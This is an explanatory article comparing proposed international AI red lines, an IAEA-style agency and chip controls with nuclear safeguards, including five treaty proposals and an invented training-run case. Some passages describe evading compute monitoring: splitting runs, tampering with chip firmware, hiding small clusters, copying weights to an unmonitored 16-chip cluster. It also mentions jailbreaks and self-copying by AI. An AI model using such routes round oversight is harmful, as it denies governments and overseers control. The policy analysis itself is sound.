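# Red lines for AI enforced by an international agency: treaty bans, audits and control of chips

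## Nuclear safeguards, AI training and the origin of the proposal

A red line for artificial intelligence is a use, behaviour, capability or kind of development of AI that states agree to prohibit in all circumstances. Many proposals for governing advanced AI make such prohibitions part of a four-part system. States bind themselves by treaty to a short list of red lines. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets standards and checks whether states and developers comply. Only states and developers with a clean record may buy the specialised chips on which advanced AI depends. The agency reports serious breaches to the United Nations, whose Security Council can order sanctions. No such treaty or agency existed in December 2026. Each of the four parts has a counterpart in the system that governments built between 1957 and 1997 to keep civil nuclear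 energy apart from nuclear weapons, and the AI proposals copy that system's institutions and much of its vocabulary.

### The IAEA and its double task

The Statute of the IAEA (1956), the agency's founding treaty, entered into force on 29 July 1957. Article II sets the agency two tasks: to spread the benefits of atomic energy worldwide, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that the help it gives or supervises does not further any military purpose. The agency's safeguards document of 1965, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), explains in its first paragraph why one body has both tasks, despite the apparent conflict of interest. The technology of peaceful nuclear energy is "closely coupled" with the technology for producing weapons material. A power reactor makes plutonium whatever its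 owner intends. A plant that enriches uranium for fuel, by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, can go on enriching it for a bomb. Helping a state with nuclear energy therefore also brought it closer to producing weapons material, so the help had to come with conditions.

The drafters expected the agency to be a supplier as well. Under the IAEA's founding Statute, members may give nuclear material to the agency, which stores it and supplies it to states with approved projects. The receiving state promises not to use the material for any military purpose and accepts inspection. If it breaks that promise and does not correct the breach, the agency can stop its assistance and take the material back. The AI proposals would likewise put conditions on access to chips, another scarce input.

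Three organs run the agency. All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. A smaller Board of Governors takes most decisions. It includes the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, the most advanced member from each region not represented among the ten, and 22 others whom the Conference elects. The Board decides by simple majority, or by two thirds on the size of the budget, and no member has a veto. The Board appoints a Director General, with the Conference's approval, to head the staff for four years. The staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn on duty.

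Under the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach at once and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The agency itself can only cut off assistance, ask for materials back and suspend a persistent violator's membership. Heavier penalties depend on the Security Council and individual governments.

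### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Article III

The Statute applies safeguards, the agency's system of declarations, accounting and inspections, only to projects that the agency supports and to activities for which states request them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which entered into force in March 1970, introduced a general duty to accept safeguards. Four of the eleven articles in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), make up the central bargain. Under Article I, states with nuclear weapons may not transfer them to anyone or help states without such weapons to acquire them. Under Article II, all other parties renounce nuclear weapons. In exchange, Article IV confirms every party's "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment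 and knowledge. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament.

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. The parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, but any of them may still leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea invoked this clause in 2003.

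Article III lets the IAEA check that states keep this promise. Its first paragraph obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to conclude an agreement with the IAEA and to accept safeguards on "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" under its control. Source material is mainly natural uranium and thorium; special fissionable material is plutonium, enriched uranium and uranium-233. The second paragraph bars all parties from providing a non-nuclear-weapon state, for peaceful purposes, with such material or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce special fissionable material, unless the material in question comes under safeguards. Under the third paragraph, safeguards must not hamper the economic or technological development of the non-nuclear-weapon states.

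The treaty contains no list of the equipment it covers, so the exporting states wrote their own. According to the IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary*, a group of treaty parties began meeting in 1971 under the Swiss official Claude Zangger and drew up a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has published guidelines since 1978 and added a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. The IAEA belongs to neither group and takes no part in their work. The exporting states decide what to control, and the agency verifies what the buyer does with the material. States negotiating an AI treaty that made chip sales depend on an agency's findings would have to decide whether to keep this division of labour.

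The treaty requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept full safeguards. The five nuclear-weapon states have made voluntary offers, under which each lists facilities and the agency chooses some of them to inspect. The United States and Britain announced the first such offers in December 1967. The American offer excluded activities "with direct national security significance". The two offers helped persuade West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries to accept the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. According to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, they have placed civil nuclear facilities under safeguards, and India also has an Additional Protocol in force, a type of supplementary agreement that the agency introduced in 1997.

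### Declaring, balancing and checking

The working rules come from a model agreement, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Earlier agreements had covered only the facilities or materials that a state specified, as an IAEA paper on the older system explains. INFCIRC/153 extended safeguards to all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. It also defined the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection" of the diversion of significant quantities of material to weapons or to "purposes unknown", and the deterrence of diversion by the risk of early discovery. Under this wording, the agency does not have to prove that anyone is building a bomb, because it is enough that material is missing and the state cannot show where it went.

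A state first describes its nuclear facilities to the agency and divides them into "material balance areas", zones where it can measure all the material that enters, leaves and remains. It sends an initial report on all the material covered by its agreement within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It then reports each change in the inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurs. At intervals, it also takes a physical inventory, in which the operator measures the material on site.

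The agency then balances the accounts, much as a bank's auditor would:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory

If a plant opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 37 kg, its books should show 103 kg. If the physical inventory finds only 102.6 kg, the missing 0.4 kg is "material unaccounted for" (MUF). The agency's formal conclusion for each area states that figure and its limits of accuracy. The figure is seldom exactly zero, because instruments have errors and material collects in pipes and filters. The uncertainty grows with the size of the plant. A plant that handled 800 kg a year and could measure it only to within one per cent would have an uncertainty of 8 kg. A thief could therefore hide a loss within the expected measurement error, a method of concealment that the *Glossary* lists as "diversion into MUF".

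Accounts can be false, so inspectors check them on site. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, make their own measurements, take samples for analysis and test the operator's instruments. For routine visits, the agency gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above five per cent, and a week's notice at most others, though it may carry out some inspections unannounced. States kept a good deal of control over inspections. They may refuse individual inspectors and have their own officials accompany those they accept. INFCIRC/153 also caps inspection time. For reactors, the yearly maximum allows one sixth of a person's working year for each. Routine inspectors may enter only the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed in advance.

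Seals and cameras cover the time between inspectors' visits. If an inspector measures the contents of a container and seals it, nobody needs to measure them again as long as the seal is intact at the next visit. Cameras and radiation monitors record whether anyone has moved fuel in the meantime. These devices are meant to counter particular tricks, and the *Glossary* mentions dummy fuel elements, falsified shipping papers, and material borrowed from another plant for the duration of an inspection. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's own figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, nearly 1,400 cameras in place, more than 24,000 seals verified, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

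### How much is significant

To plan inspections, the agency needs to know how much missing material matters and how soon it must notice the loss. The unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material "for which the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. The deadline depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it has already built and tested the rest of the weapon.

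| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Uranium enriched below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and it reminded Iran of this goal in a letter of 30 July 2025 (IAEA, 2025). A month is longer than the conversion time for the metal and the one to three weeks that the *Glossary* gives for uranium oxide, so the agency could meet its goal and still learn of a diversion after the weapon parts were ready.

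The quantities are conventions too. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium is not the minimum needed for a bomb, as is commonly believed. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it adopted that figure. Because the agency is chronically short of money, any change leads to disputes among its member states. Moore concludes that if someone can divert enough plutonium for a weapon without reaching the official figure, the system has a gap that governments should acknowledge and keep under review. A numerical threshold for regulating AI would probably face the same pressures.

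### Looking for what nobody declared

INFCIRC/153 applies to all of a state's nuclear material, including what it fails to declare, but its methods were suited to declared material. Inspectors who could visit only agreed points in known plants had little chance of finding an unknown one. The agency could request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had to consult the state first and could get access only "in agreement with the State" unless the Board declared the matter urgent. This weakness became clear in Iraq, which ran a clandestine weapons programme while its comprehensive agreement was in force. A booklet that the IAEA published in 2002 gives the discovery of that programme, and later events in North Korea, as the reason for reform. In 1993 the agency started a programme to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Some of the measures it wanted required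 new legal authority, and in May 1997 the Board approved a model agreement to provide it, the Additional Protocol.

A state that concludes an additional protocol tells the agency far more. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the state declares every stage of its fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, along with related research and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. According to an IAEA factsheet, inspectors may enter any building on a nuclear site at 2 or 24 hours' notice and may collect environmental samples elsewhere. Traces of uranium or plutonium in these samples can reveal work missing from the state's records.

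States choose whether to conclude a protocol, but it binds them once it is in force. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol at the end of 2024. Another 47 had only the agreement, and four had neither. The agency can draw its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use, only where both instruments are in force and it finds no sign of hidden activity. It first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999, forty-two years after the agency was founded. Even the broader conclusion offers only "credible assurances", and the agency concedes that absolute assurance is impossible.

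### Models, computing power and chips

An AI agency would need something to count in place of plutonium, and most proposals choose computing power. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer runs the model on large amounts of text, images or other data, compares the results with a target, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Running a finished model, called inference, applies the weights to a user's request without changing them. Training a leading model occupies a large share of a company's machines for months, while producing a single answer takes little computing. The trained weights are stored in a computer file, so anyone who obtains a copy needs only enough hardware to run the model.

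The effort of training an AI model is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The total for a training run, called its training compute, is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. A developer can therefore reach the same total with many chips in a few weeks or with fewer chips over a longer time. The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much.

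Regulators would rather limit dangerous capabilities directly, but according to Belfield, developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after its release, when thieves may already have the weights. Training compute can be known in advance, so governments have used a compute threshold as a stand-in. By 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the compute used to train GPT-4, had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny. It serves the same purpose as the significant quantity in nuclear safeguards, but people who favour thresholds disagree widely about where to set it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft treaty from the AI company Conjecture, would ban all models above 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the GPT-4 total. Belfield expects the threshold to rise with the industry, so that it always catches only the few largest models,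 while Miotti expects it to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same dangerous capability with less computing.

Training at this scale needs AI chips, processors that perform many such calculations in parallel. Developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres, large buildings that need a lot of electricity and cooling. Analysts usually state the size of a cluster in "H100 equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Data centres are expensive and hard to hide, which is largely why they appeal to people designing inspection systems.

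The supply of chips appeals to them even more. Belfield compares it with the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three. Nvidia designs more of the chips than any other company, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial source of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest circuits. Newcomers would need factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and know-how that the incumbents took decades to acquire. A handful of governments could, in principle, control who receives advanced chips. As Belfield acknowledges, the argument assumes that more computing power will keep producing more capable models and that training will keep happening in a few very large places.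 If algorithms improved enough, or if developers learned to spread a training run over many small sites, the case for governing AI through chips would be much weaker.

### The proposal of 2023

The comparison with the IAEA entered public debate within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2023 OpenAI suggested, in a post on governing superintelligence (AI far more capable than human experts), that the most advanced projects would eventually need an international authority like the IAEA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, became one of the best-known advocates of the idea. Miotti notes that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon expressed support for such a body. The early proposals followed the nuclear texts closely. Miotti's draft, for example, would commit states to negotiate an agency "for the purpose of verification of the fulfillment of its obligations", which is Article III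 of the NPT almost word for word. A later article adapts the NPT's pledge to end the nuclear arms race into a pledge to prevent an AI arms race.

"An IAEA for AI" has never had a fixed meaning. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil 2024) finds that most versions describe an institution that would set safety standards, monitor compliance with them and spread the benefits of AI, a double task like the one the IAEA took on in 1957. Some versions would also have the institution track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, which would certify how each country regulates its developers, and a separate Secure Chips Agreement, "an NPT for AI", which would bar countries without that certificate from importing advanced chips. Both works predate the Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which gave the demand for a list of prohibitions its best-known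 form.

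## How the proposals combine a ban, an agency, chips and the UN

Between 2023 and 2025, campaigners and researchers published at least five proposals that combine several of the four parts. The oldest is Miotti's draft treaty. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is a short demand for a treaty, with questions and answers attached. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and then recommends its own "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" as a list of provisions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system governments could use to stop large training runs everywhere. *An International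 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe.

### What they would forbid

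The *Global Call* would prohibit particular uses and behaviours of AI, such as letting a system decide on a nuclear launch. Its organisers give examples but don't endorse a list, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the wording. The other four proposals start from the amount of compute used to train a system.

Miotti proposes a ban on developing, possessing or using any model above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could go ahead if it showed that it had safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. By Belfield's estimates, the lower limit would have covered even GPT-2. The ban would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale when Miotti wrote. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so a state that joined Miotti's treaty today would have to withdraw products that people use every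 day.

Scher and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting existing models run. Their central prohibition is on superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft turns the prohibition into numbers:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
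- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The draft also provides that unauthorised development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The agency therefore need not prove intent, as with "purposes unknown" in the nuclear agreements.

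The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to break. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore run small experiments but would need years to break the main ban. The limit on post-training is easier to break. On the same assumptions, 16 chips reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days, so a small laboratory could illegally retrain an existing model in that time without owning any chips it had to declare.

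Better algorithms would make all these numbers outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 chips could do in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into making training methods and AI chips more efficient. Miotti would instead lower the thresholds at yearly conferences, and Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel revise them. Revision alone has a limit, however, because a threshold that kept falling would eventually apply to ordinary home computers.

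Two of the proposals do not set a specific threshold. Scholefield and colleagues would let AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, choose the threshold and decide how to calculate it. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of an initial ceiling.

### Who would check

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes that any future treaty be built on a clear list of prohibitions, auditable verification, and an independent body set up by the parties to oversee the treaty. National governments would license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international body like the IAEA could write the audit protocols and verify systems "from any company or country", a wider mandate than the IAEA has over the nuclear-weapon states. The call sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for an agreement to be in operation. In their list of next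 steps, however, the organisers ask only for a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement by then that would open the way to negotiations.

Miotti's treaty only commits states to negotiate an agency, so it would come into force without one. States would report their own large concentrations of advanced hardware. They would also promise to negotiate a procedure for admitting independent investigators, but until they agreed on one, each government would in effect inspect itself.

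Scholefield and colleagues give the main role to a network of national AI safety institutes. Institute staff would test each model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings, and accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. An institute may get this access only to models from its own country, because the work requires security clearances. The institutes would therefore have to accept one another's results, so the US government would have to trust a Chinese institute's report on a Chinese model, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues recognize this and suggest that inspections by an international institution "may be beneficial" in reducing suspicion, but do not require them.

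Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their system with income tax, where the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money, and auditors later look for cheats. In the same way, an international authority would set limits on computing. Licences and built-in controls would prevent most violations, and inspectors would look for the rest. The inspecting body, modelled on the IAEA or its counterpart for chemical weapons, would keep registers of chips and chipmaking equipment.

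Scher and colleagues describe their institutions in the most detail. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and maintain a list of permitted methods. An Executive Council would supervise it, initially with only two members, the United States and China. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and the Council could act only if both agreed. On-site inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval for every training run above 10²² FLOP. The technical body would share everything it learned with the two governments, which would also use their intelligence services to do their own verification.

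This agency would be far less independent than the IAEA, where no state has a veto. Under the draft, the Council must also approve any short-notice "challenge inspection" of a suspected site and any finding that someone has broken the rules. Read literally, these clauses let the United States or China block a finding against itself. Protection against the two strongest members depends mainly on their ability to watch each other and, if necessary, act alone.

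### Chips, penalties and the UN

Among the five proposals, the draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Sales of AI chips within and between member states would be approved by default, although the technical body would track every chip and require 14 days' notice before anyone moved one. Sales to non-members would be denied by default. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable all its large clusters and chip-making equipment during that year. The NPT, by contrast, lets a departing state keep what it has, as North Korea did.

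Al Ramiah and colleagues would build the controls into the hardware. One of their mechanisms, offline licensing, lets each chip perform a set number of operations, after which it stops or slows down until its owner obtains a new licence. This works without an internet connection. A version in firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip, could be ready within a year but would be open to tampering. Sealed hardware would resist tampering better but would take several more years to develop. A developer might also evade the limits by splitting one large run into many small ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore combine licences with export controls, production quotas and a register that tracks each chip from the factory.

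The remaining proposals that cover chips use them mainly as evidence. Miotti wants governments to declare where large concentrations of chips are. Scholefield and colleagues want cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to identify their customers and report how much those customers use. The *Global Call* does not mention control of chips.

The response to a breach is the least developed part of the proposals. Scholefield and colleagues leave member states to ensure that dangerous projects stop, which is of little use if the state itself wants the project to continue. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose fines, loss of access to components and coordinated sanctions. In Miotti's treaty, governments report suspected projects to the UN Security Council, but the text specifies no further response. Scher and colleagues' draft allows force as a last resort, normally after other steps that include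 an appeal to the Security Council. The *Global Call* presents the UN chiefly as the place to negotiate a treaty.

| Proposal | What it forbids | Who checks | Lever | After a breach | What it leaves vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Uses and behaviours on a list that states have yet to agree | IAEA-like body and national regulators | National licences | National penalties | The prohibitions; any role for chips; the response if a state is the offender |
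| Miotti | Models above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI and superintelligence | Governments, until they create an agency | Declarations of hardware | Report to the Security Council | The agency's powers; inspections; access to chips |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Further development of a model that auditors find too risky | AI safety institutes and private auditors | Permission to continue | Home state stops the project | The threshold; how much risk is too much; the response if the home state refuses |
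| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above a compute threshold | IAEA-like body and national regulators | Chip licences, export controls, quotas | Fines, loss of components, sanctions | The threshold; the legal form of the body; hardware still in development |
| Scher and colleagues | Superintelligence; training above 10²⁴ FLOP; post-training above 10²³; some research | US–Chinese council, its technical body and national intelligence | Monitored sites; chip sales to members only | Loss of hardware, sanctions, force as a last resort | Technical annexes; the exact limits on research; a finding against the US or China |

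### Permission or a halt

The five proposals fall into two groups. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the *Global Call* would let a developer train a model of any size as long as it passes the checks. The *Global Call*'s organisers want prohibitions on the worst risks so that safe innovation can continue. The Pause Button and the treaties of Miotti and of Scher and colleagues would bar everyone from training above a fixed limit, however careful they are. The groups overlap somewhat, because these two treaties have a lower band in which developers need only meet conditions or obtain approval, and Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions above the limit for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The Pause Button's hardware could also serve either group, because an authority could use it to grant licences as well as refuse them.

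The choice reflects a disagreement about whether anyone would recognise a dangerous model in time. An agreement that grants permission depends on competent examiners being able to find the danger while the model is still in development, and on the developer being able to remove it or stop. The compute threshold is only what Scholefield and colleagues call an "initial filter", used to select models for examination. If governments set it somewhat too low, examiners audit some harmless models unnecessarily.

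Scher and colleagues assume that developers cannot confidently predict what a model will be able to do before they train it and have no dependable way to give it safe goals, and that with superintelligence a single failure could be final. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities find only the dangers that someone has thought of. Both groups treat the compute threshold as a limit that nobody should cross, so its exact position matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they considered models of that size safe with the algorithms of 2025 and wanted a margin. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties from 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much, but does not ban models for reaching that level alone.

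The two families of proposals hardly differ in their view of the present state of testing. Scholefield and colleagues call evaluation an immature science and quote the UK's AI safety institute, which said in 2024 that tests could not certify a system as safe. But they would still go ahead with several imperfect checks at once: tests of the model, audits of the company and, where the institutes ask for it, a written argument from the developer that the risks stay below a set level. Scher and colleagues would wait, possibly for decades, until researchers had a record of solving such problems. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify this, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. They acknowledge that their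 plan would forgo benefits from AI, end the American lead in the field and create new powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. Someone who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand has much less reason to accept these drawbacks.

A halt also becomes harder to design the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues built their rules around training because, in August 2025, running existing models did not seem to contribute much towards building superintelligence. Once a model can do a substantial part of AI research, they write, an agreement must also control its everyday use, which would require more intrusive inspection. By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so negotiators who started from this draft would probably have to add such controls. MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole scheme at once, and its *Summary* (2026)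 outlines a gradual route that begins with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

### One training run from start to finish

An invented case makes the links between the parts easier to see. A company in a middle-sized member state wants to train a general-purpose model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, half the maximum in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It has 500 H100s in one data centre. Each is rated at 989 trillion operations per second, and in practice they achieve half of that:

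500 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

(5 × 10²³) ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 2 million seconds, or about 23 days

If the company simply let the run continue, it would cross the 10²⁴ limit on day 47.

**Notification.** Before starting a training run, the company must report it and show the agency its code, its data and the planned total of FLOP. The company has a reason to comply because the agency already knows about its chips. Under the draft, each government lists its large clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force and updates the list at least every 90 days. Keeping the company's cluster off the list would be a breach whatever the chips were used for, but someone would still have to find them. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A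 site with 500 chips might stay hidden unless sales records or an employee revealed it.

**Audit.** American and Chinese inspectors read the code, confirm that it uses only permitted methods, and sign. On day 12, about halfway through, auditors test a saved copy of the model and find that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company may not have broken a rule, because the example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* forbids deploying systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction, and the company has deployed nothing. The auditors need the power to intervene before anyone crosses the line. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body pause a run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The auditors also need an agreed measure of how much help is too much, or the company will dispute the result.

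**Adverse finding.** The company announces that it has stopped training and is now using the chips to serve customers with an older model. But training requires much faster connections between chips than serving customers does, and on day 16 the network monitors still record the traffic of a training run. Another member state lodges a complaint. The company's government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, which takes the case to day 21, two days before the model is complete. The Executive Council must then decide. The United States and China readily agree that there has been a violation, because the company belongs to neither. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, an AI safety institute could reach its verdict without a council, but the company's own government would then have to enforce it.

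**Loss of chips.** A ban on new sales would hurt the company in later years, as its chips wore out, but to stop this run the agency has to control the chips already installed. Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch off any hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify, and they allow for devices that let the Council disable chips remotely. Without such devices, the inspectors depend on the local government to cut the power. Under the licences that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, the agency could stop the run on day 14 if it issued licences weekly and refused the one due that day. If it had licensed the whole run on the first day, each chip would have a budget of 10²¹ operations and could finish its share without another licence. Licensing also depends on the audit, because a chip can count its own operations but cannot detect whether the model it is training has failed a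 test. The ban on sales needs the cooperation of the few countries that make chips, which would have to accept the agency's finding.

**Referral.** The government refuses to act, so the agency reports the case to the UN Security Council. It can attach the register entry, the signed approval, the test results and the network records. Without this evidence, the Council would have to weigh one government's claims against another's. Unlike the agency, the Council can order sanctions that also bind states outside the agreement, which might otherwise sell the company its next chips. It is unlikely to do so by day 23. By then the finished model is a file that an employee can copy. A cluster of 16 H100s is just small enough to need no monitoring, and its 1,280 gigabytes of memory can hold more than a trillion weights at one byte each. The company could therefore keep running the model there while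 the sanctions took effect.

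## What a red line is and which ones can be checked

The company in the invented case could plausibly deny that it had broken any rule, because the rule forbade deploying a dangerous model but not training one. The wording of a rule determines what an inspector has to prove. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". An ordinary safety rule, by contrast, allows a dangerous activity once someone has reduced the risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of red lines to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable no matter how well they are managed.

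### One danger, four prohibitions

A prohibition can target how people use AI, how the system behaves, what it is able to do, or how developers build it. For biological weapons, a rule on use would forbid people from using AI to design a pathogen. A rule on behaviour would require the model to refuse every request for such help, even when users try to trick it. A rule on capability would forbid models that could give the help, even if no one had asked for it. A rule on development would forbid the training runs most likely to produce such models.

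| Kind of red line | Example | Who must comply | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | No AI system decides on a nuclear launch | Governments, companies, users | Evidence of what people did with the system |
| Behaviour | No AI system copies itself without approval | Developers and operators | Logs and tests of what the system does |
| Capability | No AI system gives substantial help with biological weapons | Developers | Tests of the most the system can do |
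| Development | Nobody trains a model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers and data-centre owners | Records of chips and training runs |

The difference between behaviour and capability matters most when safeguards fail. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen but has been trained to refuse already breaks a rule on capability. It still complies with a rule on behaviour until somebody finds a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets round its safety training.

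*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that rules on behaviour need proof in advance because no fine can repair an irreversible loss of control. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the international debate is largely about capabilities and about making developers show, before release, that a model lacks a specified capability. Existing rules in the twenty jurisdictions fit that debate poorly, so many governments would have to write new law to carry out such a treaty.

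### Treaties, declarations and company thresholds

People use the term "red line" for commitments of very different strength. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, the first binding treaty on AI, opened for signature in September 2024. It requires its parties to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but sets no limits on particular technologies.

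A political declaration records what governments intend. In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The *Global Call*'s organisers reasonably cite both as proof that consensus is possible, but neither gives outsiders the right to inspect anything. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to the UK government, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, but they did not yet adopt any.

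Sixteen companies made separate commitments in Seoul to publish frameworks explaining the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be intolerable. The UK government stressed the companies' pledge to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are enough. These thresholds are not red lines under the *Global Call*'s definition, because a company may cross them if it takes precautions.

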